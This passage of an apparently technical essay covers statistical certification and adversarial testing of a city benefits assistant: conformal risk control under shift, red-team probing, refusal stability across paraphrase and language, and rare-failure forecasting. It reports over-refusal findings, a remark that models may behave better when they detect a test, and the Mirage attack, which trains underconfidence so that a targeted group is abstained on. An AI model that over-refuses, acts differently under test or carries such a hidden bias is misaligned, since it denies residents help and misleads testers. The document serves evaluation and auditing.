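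The same spread appears in real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set a 10% limit on the share of a gut polyp's pixels that a model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. Some of that variation came from the limited number of test images.

A city buying one assistant needs a guarantee that holds with high probability for the calibration set in use. Converting an average guarantee into this kind makes the limit much looser. The simplest method, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe and call weak, divides the limit by the permitted chance of failure. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit becomes 5% / 5%, or 100%, which rules nothing out. Their improved version splits the calibration set into three parts and uses the strictest of the three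 thresholds, which gives a limit of 13.6%.

It is better to test for a high-probability guarantee from the start. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% joint limit, the average guarantee allows 49 wrong answers, while a Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence allows 38. The stricter bound reduces coverage somewhat, but it applies to the specific threshold the supplier is selling.

Kotte uses the name "conformal risk control" for high-probability limits on selective risk, although the original guarantee limited risk only on average and only for losses that satisfy the condition. A reader therefore can't tell from the name alone which guarantee a supplier is offering.

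Without distribution shift, these certificates seem to work. Over five random splits, Kotte issued 409 certificates with a betting version of the test, and only one had an error rate above its limit on the test data. But in the main run, only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit received a certificate, and 72 of those were for a single easy task, extracting fields from documents.

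### A new prompt can end the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when the live inputs or the serving configuration differ from those used for calibration. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for the small model Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk. When they kept the threshold but changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A more formally worded prompt raised it only to 7.8%.

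Setting a new threshold on examples with the reasoning prompt reduced selective risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The original certificate remained valid for the original prompt, but an operator who edited the prompt without recalibrating would have had twice the certified error rate.

Several methods try to preserve a guarantee under shift, each by replacing exchangeability with another assumption. A tester has to decide whether the new assumption is any more believable than exchangeability.

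### Weighting the calibration examples

If the mix of questions changes, the supplier can weight each calibration example by the density ratio, which is how common that kind of question is in live use relative to the calibration set. This restores the guarantee if the ratio is known, every kind of live question appears in the calibration set, and the assistant is as likely to be right on a given question as before. Weighting therefore can't restore the guarantee for questions about a new disability payment, which the calibration set lacks, or after a change to the prompt, which can alter the assistant's accuracy.

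In practice the ratio is an estimate, or the supplier just gives more weight to recent or similar examples. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, give a bound for weights of this kind, building on earlier work by Barber and colleagues:

chance of a violation ≤ α + 2 × Σ (weight of example) × (distance of example)

A violation is a new score above the threshold. The distance between an old example and the current one is the total variation distance between their score distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event. The bound assumes that scores are independent given the prompts and that the weights depend only on the prompts. If α is 5% and every distance is 0.03, the limit becomes 11%. Nobody can measure these distances directly, so Opoku and Banahene say the bound describes how the penalty grows but can't serve as a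 certificate.

Labelling examples from the new distribution may help more than weighting. Salem and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge after setting its threshold on the harder MMLU-Pro. The model answered 29% of the ARC questions, and weighting raised this to 38%. When the threshold was set only on labelled ARC questions, the model answered none with 25 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Twenty-five labels were too few because it takes at least 29 answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

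### Separate thresholds for groups

A supplier who expects the mix of questions to change can certify each group separately. If selective risk is within the limit in every group, it is within the limit for any mix of those groups.

Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC Challenge by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then evaluating on a mix in which half were hard. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which selective risk exceeded 10%. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence in the first two columns of results and by another model's confidence in the last two.

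| Model | One threshold | Threshold per group | One threshold, outside difficulty | Threshold per group, outside difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Qwen's average selective risk with a single threshold was 9.9%, so it often exceeded the limit only slightly. But even with no change in the mix, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% allowed. Some of that is noise from measuring the error rate on a finite test half. All 500 trials reshuffled the same 1,172 questions, so the zeros are weaker evidence than 500 independent tests would be.

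The method named in the paper's title keeps separate thresholds but corrects for the number of groups, so that all of them meet the limit at once with the stated confidence. It also arranges the groups in a hierarchy. If a question fails its own group's threshold, or the group has too little data to set one, the system tries the threshold of the broader group above. Salem and colleagues tested this version on ARC only with an unchanged mix, so the results in the table come from the simpler method. The hierarchical version never exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma.

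The certificates assume that the groups capture whatever is changing. They don't apply if the assistant gets worse at hard questions or if residents ask about something that belongs to no group. Certification also uses up data quickly. A 5% limit requires at least 59 answers per group with no errors, or 104 per group with ten groups and a Bonferroni correction, and far more if some answers are wrong.

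### Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives

If someone grades replies soon after the assistant gives them, the supplier can keep adjusting the threshold. One standard rule changes the working error level after each step:

new level = old level + γ × (α − e)

Here e is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An error lowers the level, which makes the system more cautious, and a run of steps without errors raises it again. After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (Tγ). Opoku and Banahene prove this for any sequence of inputs and any weights, following a 2021 result by Gibbs and Candès. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an average error rate within about 1 percentage point of 5% after 10,000 steps, but only within about 10 points after 1,000.

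This guarantee needs no assumption about the shift, but it is weak because it limits only the average error rate. An assistant that made no errors for 19 weeks and nothing but errors in the 20th would average 5%. Meeting the guarantee also doesn't distinguish good methods from mediocre ones, since every online method that Opoku and Banahene tried on streams of real model outputs reached the long-run target. Weighting past prompts by similarity, the idea they set out to study, gave no consistent gain over using a well-chosen window of recent examples.

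For a benefits office, feedback may be the harder requirement to meet, because the office might not learn whether the assistant was right about a payment until months later, when a caseworker decides the claim.

### Kotte's transfers between datasets

Kotte tested large shifts by applying thresholds set on news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia text, and thresholds set on trivia questions to questions typed into Google. With a fixed threshold, selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, it stayed within the limit because the system answered almost nothing.

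The new datasets were very hard for the models, with base error rates between 40% and 84%. At those rates, the minimum-abstention bound alone required the models to withhold at least a third of their answers, and in some cases more than four fifths. In Kotte's main results, no setting for these two kinds of task qualified for a 10% certificate even without a shift. The transfers therefore show old thresholds failing badly on new datasets, which is slightly different from valid certificates failing.

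An online rule also broke the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes Kotte tried. This is poor evidence against online adjustment, because the rule as printed appears to have the wrong sign. It lowers the confidence threshold after an error, which lets more answers through, and raises it after an abstention. The results fit that reading, since many runs ended up answering nearly everything and getting about half of it wrong, while others answered little or nothing. Reversing the sign would still not have kept selective risk within the 10% limit. The rule counts abstentions as zero error, so at best it holds the joint rate at 10%, and selective risk is then higher whenever the system abstains.

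### Continuous monitoring

Kotte's third method kept a running upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, valid at all times, and released an answer only when the bound was within the limit. It abstained on every input in all 16 transfers, so it never exceeded the limit. A monitor like this certifies nothing when the task is too hard, which is correct but leaves residents without answers. It was useful on easier tasks. With one 14-billion-parameter model, it answered 65% of inputs on the document task under a 10% limit, with no errors, and 97% of inputs on news articles under a 40% limit, with an error rate of 25.8%.

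The monitor needs full feedback: labels for the drafts it withholds as well as for the answers it gives. Kotte proves that this is unavoidable. If a system learns only from answers it has released, the first one after a shift could be wrong, and at that point its error rate is 100%. A method that had to keep the running error rate within the limit at all times, whatever the shift, could therefore never safely release a first answer.

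A city that grades only the answers its AI system releases can still use a betting test to detect a breach, but only after residents have received the wrong answers.

Even with full feedback, the monitor can react late, because its bound describes the average error rate over all answers so far. Suppose an assistant has given 10,000 answers at one threshold, 2% of them wrong, and then a change in the law makes every new answer wrong. Kotte's formula gives a margin of about 1.6 percentage points for a single threshold at 95% confidence. With that margin, the monitor would release around 140 wrong answers before it stopped. A monitor that used only recent answers would react faster but have less data for its bound.

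### Certifying coverage too, or refusing to certify

Most of these methods don't guarantee a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a certificate that matches claim A much more closely. It states that, under the new mix of questions, selective risk is at most α and coverage is at least β. If the data can't support both bounds at a single threshold, the procedure issues no certificate.

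The two halves need different data. The supplier's labelled questions provide the evidence about errors, after weighting, on the assumption that a given question is as likely to be answered wrongly as before. The city's own questions provide the evidence about coverage, and they don't need labels because anyone can see whether the assistant answered. The amounts required grow roughly as

- labelled questions: β / (κs)²
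- unlabelled questions: β / s²

The slack, s, is the gap between the promised floor and the highest coverage at which the system could meet the error limit. The other quantity, κ, is how far the error rate on questions near that highest coverage exceeds the limit. If the assistant could answer 80% of the new questions within the limit, a floor of 70% leaves 10 points of slack. Raising the floor to 75% halves the slack and requires about four times as much labelled data. In a simulation built to match the theory, the amount of labelled data needed followed this pattern almost exactly, growing in proportion to s^−2.002.

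These guarantees depend on knowing something about the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that if we know only that no question has become more than, say, twice as common, no valid procedure can reliably certify every system that comfortably meets both limits, however much data it has. Residents rarely type the same question twice, so samples can't show exactly which questions have become more common, and those may be the ones the assistant gets wrong. If the selective risk was 4% in the supplier's test, doubling the frequency of those questions would raise it to 8% at the same coverage. The proof uses limits of 50% for both error and coverage, so it doesn't establish how bad the problem is near claim A's limits.

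To get around this, the supplier has to divide questions into groups before seeing the data and assume that the groups' proportions may change but the mix of questions within each group does not. Even then, certification is much harder when the weights have to be estimated. Of 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 with exact weights and 8 with estimated ones, with no false certificates in either case. In one setting, reliable certification took about 16,000 examples with known weights and just over a million with estimated ones. Using more groups makes the assumption more plausible but requires more examples. With about a million examples, the procedure certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8 and never with 16.

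Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, and moved to NewsQA, which uses news stories, requiring selective risk of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%. The procedure refused to certify in all 2,000 attempts, half with Llama-3-8B and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A separate check with the NewsQA labels suggests that these limits were out of reach, which the refusals alone don't show because the procedure rarely certifies anything. At a selective risk of 10%, the highest coverage was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. An estimate that ignored uncertainty approved Llama 99.9% of the time, even though the true selective risk was about 28%.

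### Questions to put to a supplier's certificate

A supplier who offers the city a conformal certificate for the benefits assistant should be able to answer these questions in writing.

1. Which rate does the certificate limit? The supplier should give the formula, including what it divides by.
2. Does it certify a coverage floor at the same threshold? If it limits only the joint rate, the city can divide that limit by the floor to get a limit on selective risk.
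3. Does it hold on average over calibration sets, or with a stated confidence for this one?
4. Where did the calibration examples come from, and did the supplier use them for anything else? Training the confidence score on them, or trying out several scores and keeping the best, breaks the argument.
5. Who labelled them? When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, because a mostly accurate model then appears to make more errors. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would have the opposite effect and make the threshold too lax.
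6. Which serving configuration did the supplier use, including the exact system prompt?
7. Which changes does the certificate still cover, and under what assumption? "Robust to shift" could mean known weights, fixed groups or a long-run average.
8. What ends it? The supplier should name the events that require recalibration and say who will pay for the new labels.

Few suppliers will have a good answer to the seventh question. The city can still use a certificate that doesn't cover distribution shift, as long as it treats the certificate as applying only to last spring's questions and also tests a sample of its own.

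### Why a limit on errors doesn't cover refusals

None of these certificates covers claim B unless the supplier builds one for it. If the assistant drafts a false declaration of income exactly as the resident asked, the measure in claim A doesn't count that as an error. Over-refusal can even help a certificate for errors, because a refused question counts as unanswered and can't add to the joint error rate. Prohibited requests are also rare, so a calibration set taken from ordinary traffic might contain only a handful.

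Conformal risk control can limit missed refusals if the assistant has a filter that scores how likely each request is to break the policy. The loss is 1 when the assistant helps with a prohibited request, and making the filter stricter never increases it. With no misses in the calibration set, 99 prohibited requests are enough to limit the miss rate to 1% on average, while establishing that limit with 95% confidence takes 299. Over-refusal rises as the filter gets stricter, so the supplier would have to test it separately at the chosen setting.

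Even that certificate would assume that future prohibited requests are exchangeable with the ones in the calibration set. A request that a resident makes once, in ordinary words, might satisfy this assumption. But the assumption fails when someone rewrites a refused request until the filter lets it through, because each version depends on how the filter treated the last one.

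## What adversarial probing can show

A random sample of prohibited requests shows how the benefits assistant treats typical ones. In adversarial probing, the tester instead picks each input because it seems likely to cause a failure, often after seeing how the assistant handled earlier ones. This can uncover failures that a random sample would almost never contain.

### Three claims and what refutes them

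"The assistant doesn't draft false declarations" could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What refutes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of prohibited requests from a stated population succeed | A random sample with too many failures for a 1% rate | A random sample with few enough failures, such as none in 299 |
| No request in a stated set succeeds | One failure | A test of every request in the set, or a proof |
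| A searcher with a stated budget finds no failure | A failure found by the same kind of searcher within that budget | Repeated searches that find nothing, using a method known to find faults |

One counterexample is enough to refute the second claim, but a search that finds nothing doesn't confirm it, because a different searcher might succeed.

A supplier who claims that no request succeeds also has to say what counts as a failure. Most models generate text partly at random, so the assistant might refuse a request 999 times and then comply once. If the claim covers every reply the model could give, testing each request once doesn't establish it, even for a small set of requests.

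For the third claim, the supplier has to describe who searched, what access they had and how long they searched. "Three caseworkers with ordinary accounts found no failure in 40 hours" is testable, because another three caseworkers can repeat the search. A failure that a specialist finds in 400 hours doesn't refute it, though the city may care more about what a specialist can find.

### From one failure to a rate

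Suppose a tester tries 2,000 prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, and the assistant drafts a false declaration in response to three of them. The ratio 3/2,000 depends on the tester's skill as well as on the assistant, so it doesn't estimate how often residents would succeed. To estimate that, the tester needs a fresh random sample:

1. Repeat the successful prompt, say 50 times in new chats. The search selected it because it worked, so the success may have been a rare draw.
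2. Describe the kind of request without mentioning the result, for example "asks to leave a second job off the declaration".
3. Collect 200 new requests of that kind at random, leaving out the original.
4. Count the failures.

If the assistant complies with 30 of the 200, its failure rate for this kind of request is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%. If such requests make up 4% of all prohibited ones, they add 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, more than half of claim B's 1% allowance. Estimating the miss rate for the other 96% still requires a separate sample.

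The 4% can change once people learn about the weakness. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. If residents shared the idea and these requests grew to 20% of the prohibited ones, they would add 3 points.

### What a clean search is worth

If a search finds nothing, the assistant may be safe or the searcher may be weak. Kaur separates these explanations with two probabilities. One is q₁, the chance that the search procedure elicits a failure from an unsafe model, and the other is q₀, the same chance for an acceptably safe model. A clean result in n independent trials then carries

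n × |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))| bits

of evidence. Each bit doubles the odds that the model is the safe one, provided q₁ is larger than q₀. Kaur's illustrative values give these results for a single trial:

| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 1 |

In the first row, an unsafe model survives the search 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so a clean result is nine times as likely from the safe model. In the last row, the search nearly always succeeds against both, so neither a clean result nor a failure helps the tester tell them apart, although a failure would still refute a claim that the model never fails. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a test is good unless the tester also knows q₀.

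A discriminating search can be far more efficient than the fixed benchmarks whose false-certification rates Kaur calculated. If the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000, a benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts to match the search's 3.17 bits of evidence.

A whole probing campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, counting them as 100 trials would overstate the evidence. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes.

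To estimate q₁, the tester needs reference models with known faults. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures find the fault. For the benefits assistant, the supplier could prepare 20 versions with a deliberate fault, such as drafting false declarations for one type of payment, and 20 versions that extensive testing has shown to be acceptable. Testers would run one campaign on each version without knowing whether it had the fault.

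Suppose the tester finds failures in 18 of the faulty versions and 2 of the acceptable ones. The estimates of q₁ and q₀ are then 0.9 and 0.1, but with so few versions, q₁ could plausibly be as low as 0.72 and q₀ as high as 0.28 (one-sided 95% bounds). At those bounds, a campaign that finds no failures provides only 1.3 bits of evidence and multiplies the odds that the assistant is acceptable by 2.5 instead of 9. The tester should use 2.5, though this figure still assumes that the deliberate faults are about as hard to find as accidental ones. It would also be too high if the real assistant behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

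### Harmless variations

A probe doesn't have to be an attack. The tester can change something that should make no difference under the policy and see whether the decision changes. For the benefits assistant, such changes include:

- Paraphrase: "Can I get help with my rent?" becomes "Is there any support for paying rent?"
- Translation: the resident asks the same question in Polish.
- Reordering: the resident gives their savings before their income instead of after.
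- Irrelevant instructions: the resident asks for bullet points, or for a short reply, which was enough to undo most of the abstention in Moon's trained models.

If the decision changes, the tester knows that at least one of the two decisions was wrong without having to work out which. Consistent decisions aren't necessarily right, since an assistant that refuses everything is also consistent.

Telling a model who the user is can change whether it refuses a request. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, with and without a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. For the English texts, the statement raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. The refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model,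 rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. The other two models hardly refused anything either way. The paragraphs came from only 200 judgments, so they aren't fully independent, but that can't explain a 50-point rise on identical texts.

The tester has to confirm that a variation is harmless. For example, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that when the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised one model's abstention rate by 41.3 points (95% interval 36.0 to 46.3). But the insistent message asked the model to confirm a claim, and "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention, so the message changed the task as well as the tone.

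Paraphrases need the same check. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built clusters of harmless prompts and found that two models with almost the same refusal rate could differ greatly in consistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but by the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals conflicted strongly with similar prompts it had accepted, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. However, the researchers used an automatic similarity score to check whether paraphrases kept the original meaning, and their minimum of 0.60 was low enough to admit paraphrases with real differences in meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) was stricter, keeping 262 of 285 rewritten prompts. These asked models to choose, for example, whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and paraphrasing made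 no reliable difference to the choices of the four models tested.

Translating a request can change both whether a model refuses it and how well the model understands it. Dahir (2026) gave four small models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali in *SomaliBench Eval*. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English but only 60 in Somali. All 40 changes were away from refusal, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the model complied with only 10 of those 40 requests, and its other 30 replies were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

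Under Claim B, any reply that withholds the prohibited help is a refusal, so Gemma's miss rate in Somali would be 10%, not 40%. By the same count, Aya-23-8B would look safer in Somali, where it complied with 4 requests, than in English, where it complied with 17. This would be misleading, because in Dahir's control test Aya gave a helpful answer to 2% of 50 harmless Somali requests and refused 34%. Tests in a new language should therefore always include permitted requests.

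Newer models vary too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine language configurations tested. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

### A paired test on changed decisions

A model's decision to refuse can change between runs of the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models five times at each of several temperatures. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the grader, and others may have been between partial and full compliance, which the labels counted separately.

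A paraphrase test therefore needs a baseline for random variation, just as a threshold test does. The tester can measure this variation by running each original request twice and its paraphrase once. If the paraphrase makes no difference, all three decisions come from the same distribution. The paraphrase's decision should then differ from the other two about as often as the decision from the second run of the original does.

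Suppose the tester does this with 400 borderline permitted requests, of which the assistant refuses 60 in the first run.

| Compared with the first run | Requests |
|---|---|
| Only the paraphrase gets a different decision | 31 |
| Only the second run gets a different decision | 12 |
| Both get a different decision | 5 |
| Neither does | 352 |

Paraphrasing a request changed 36 of 400 decisions (9%), while repeating it word for word changed 17 (4.25%). Of these, 31 changed only under paraphrase and 12 only under repetition. If paraphrasing had no more effect than repetition, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 185 tests, so the assistant is probably sensitive to wording.

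The overall refusal rate might not reveal any of this. If 19 of the 36 changes were from answering to refusing and 17 were the reverse, the assistant would refuse 62 paraphrases, compared with 60 originals. Missing the changes may be acceptable if the claim is only about average rates, but if the claim is that the assistant follows a rule, all 36 changes count against it, and so do the 17 that came from repetition alone.

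### Extrapolating to rare failures

A test with 1,000 requests can't directly show what will happen over 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it contains the failure. Two requests that both draw a refusal on the first attempt can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a million and one in 50.

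The method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of requests and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p, from repeated replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
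4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

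Small probabilities also add up over many requests, so a failure somewhere can be likely even if no single request is dangerous by itself.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

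The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes these ratios less alarming than they sound, but a city shouldn't treat a single forecast as precise. The method did better in a smaller experiment that looked for a key term in repeated replies. In three cases out of four, it correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

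The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, only in greater numbers. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift or attackers who adapt to the model's replies. The method also assumes that the top ten scores show the shape of the tail. If a rare kind of request is absent from the sample, extrapolating from those scores won't reveal it.

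Searching directly for the worst request avoids some of these assumptions but introduces others. The search may find a failure so unusual that no resident would trigger it, or miss a common one because it covers the wrong requests.

### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Could a system abstain reliably on any inputs at all, including ones an adversary chose? Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for some learning problems, provided the system sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. Their procedure has three steps:

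1. Train a rule that fits the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with it on all the training examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such alternative remains.

The procedure can't stop while the trained rule still gets many answers wrong, because the true rule would then be one of those alternatives. The unlabelled batch matters because an adversary may repeat a single error many times, and the copies look suspicious only as a group.

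The theorem limits two rates to at most ε. One is the share of all test inputs that the system answers wrongly, which is the joint error rate. The other is the share of the original test inputs, before the adversary altered any, on which it would abstain. With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs,

ε = √((2d / n) × log₂ 2n) + (1 / n) × log₂(1 / δ)

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The complexity of the class of rules is d, its *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

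The abstention rate on the altered batch can exceed ε by at most the fraction of inputs the adversary changed. Liu and colleagues note that this line of research guarantees no minimum coverage. If the adversary changes every input, the system may abstain on all of them.

Claim A does follow if the change is limited. With ε at 3.5% and at most 26.5% of the questions altered, coverage is at least 70%. Dividing the 3.5% joint limit by 70% gives at most 5%, as claim A states. For a simple class with d = 10, the formula gives 95% confidence in this with about 315,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. A large language model, with billions of parameters, would have such a high VC dimension that the bound would be useless.

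The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and doesn't change. It could cover questions about unfamiliar family circumstances, but not a change in the law that makes old answers wrong. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If η is 1%, that combined rate could be about 10%.

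Kalai and Kanade note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that this kind of guarantee provably requires both the option to abstain and the unlabelled test inputs. They also reduced the computation it needs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave efficient algorithms for simple classes such as halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary.

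In a second paper, Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount c, the expected cost per test input is at most

c × (distance between training and test distributions) + (2d / n) × log₂ 3n

The distance is total variation, as before. If c is 0.1, the distance is 30%, d is 10 and n is 10,000, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03, or 0.06. The first term comes from the shift, and more training data can't reduce it. This bound needs fewer examples than the earlier one, but it limits only the combined loss from errors and abstentions, not each separately.

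A live service usually has to respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model of this setting in which an adversary can insert extra inputs. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary. The system never learns which inputs the adversary inserted.

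In this setting, a system can make far fewer errors if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that without this knowledge, the combined number of wrong answers and needless abstentions over T inputs must be at least of order √T for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which contains ordinary inputs, and the system can't tell which. Each abstention therefore has about a 1/√T chance of being needless. Each answer has a similar chance of being wrong, because about one input in √T has an unexpected label. Over T inputs, either choice leads to about √T errors.

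Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, have since worked out how far a system can trade mistakes for needless abstentions. With a known distribution, a VC dimension of 1 and a million inputs, their method makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions. With an unknown distribution and an adversary who chooses the inserted inputs in advance, balancing the two errors gives on the order of 1,000 of each. Cutting mistakes to the order of 32 raises needless abstentions to the order of 32,000, and for the hardest classes no method can do substantially better.

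Essentially the same trade-off holds if the system never learns the right answer after abstaining, as is usually the case in a benefits office. But the office wouldn't get the figure of 48 mistakes, because the method that gives this figure needs exact probabilities under the distribution of ordinary questions, and the office has only a sample of those questions.

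## Testing when the supplier or the model may mislead

Besides users who hunt for weaknesses, the supplier and the model can also be adversaries. The supplier may want a good test result however the assistant behaves, and the model may behave better when it detects a test.

### Exclusion disguised as caution

Suppose the supplier of the benefits assistant earns a bonus when benefit spending falls, and so wants residents with disputed disability claims to give up. Giving these residents wrong answers is risky because a tester would count the errors. The supplier could more safely make the assistant less confident about their questions, so that it abstains and sends the residents to the helpline. If these questions are 5% of the total, and the assistant answers none of them but 78% of the rest, its coverage is 74.1% and claim A can still hold.

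Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed how to train a model this way and named the attack Mirage. For people outside the chosen group, training proceeds as usual. For people inside it, training pulls the model's probabilities towards these targets:

- the correct option: ε + (1 − ε) / C
- every other option: (1 − ε) / C

Here C is the number of options and ε is a small number that the supplier chooses. With eight payments and ε = 0.15, the correct payment gets about 25.6% and each of the others about 10.6%. The correct payment still ranks first, so an accuracy test does not detect a problem, but 25.6% is far below a threshold of 85%.

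Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack on five classification tasks. In the credit task, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Task | Share targeted | Accuracy before, after | Calibration error before, after | Error in the targeted confidence range | Proof time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
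| Synthetic points | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 3.3, 9.1 | 37 | 0.033 seconds |
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9 | 0.73 seconds |
| Photographs of objects | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58 | under 333 seconds |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 33 | 333 seconds |

Accuracy barely changed in any task, but calibration worsened in all of them because the model was now right far more often than its confidence implied.

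### Checking calibration without seeing the model

A tester could look for this underconfidence directly, but a dishonest supplier might invent the confidence scores, and even an honest one may not want to hand over the model. Confidential Guardian, the remedy that Rabanser and colleagues propose, gets round both problems with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that hidden information has some property without revealing anything else about it. It works as follows:

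1. The supplier commits to a model, which fixes it cryptographically without revealing it.
2. The tester provides a reference set of labelled examples.
3. For each example, the supplier proves that the committed model produced the stated probabilities.
4. The supplier groups the predictions by confidence and proves that average confidence and accuracy differ by less than an agreed tolerance in every group. The tester learns only whether the model passed.

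Step 4 checks each confidence range separately because an overall average can hide a large error in a small group. In the credit task, the overall calibration error after the attack was 2.9 points, but in the targeted range it was 11 points.

Step 3 alone would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues prove that a supplier can always build a network that changes the scores in a chosen region and leaves all other scores unchanged. That network would still pass a proof of correct computation, because it does compute the scores it reports.

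On a laptop, the proof for a reference set of 1,000 examples would take 33 seconds on the synthetic task, while on the face images it is estimated to take almost four days and require about 1.3 terabytes of communication. The face model is tiny compared with a large language model, so proofs of this kind are a long way from practical for a chatbot.

The method also fails if the reference set misses the people the supplier targeted. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference set, the attack became much harder to detect. A random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would include only about 22 from the credit task's target group, so the tester has to guess which groups might be targeted and collect extra examples from them.

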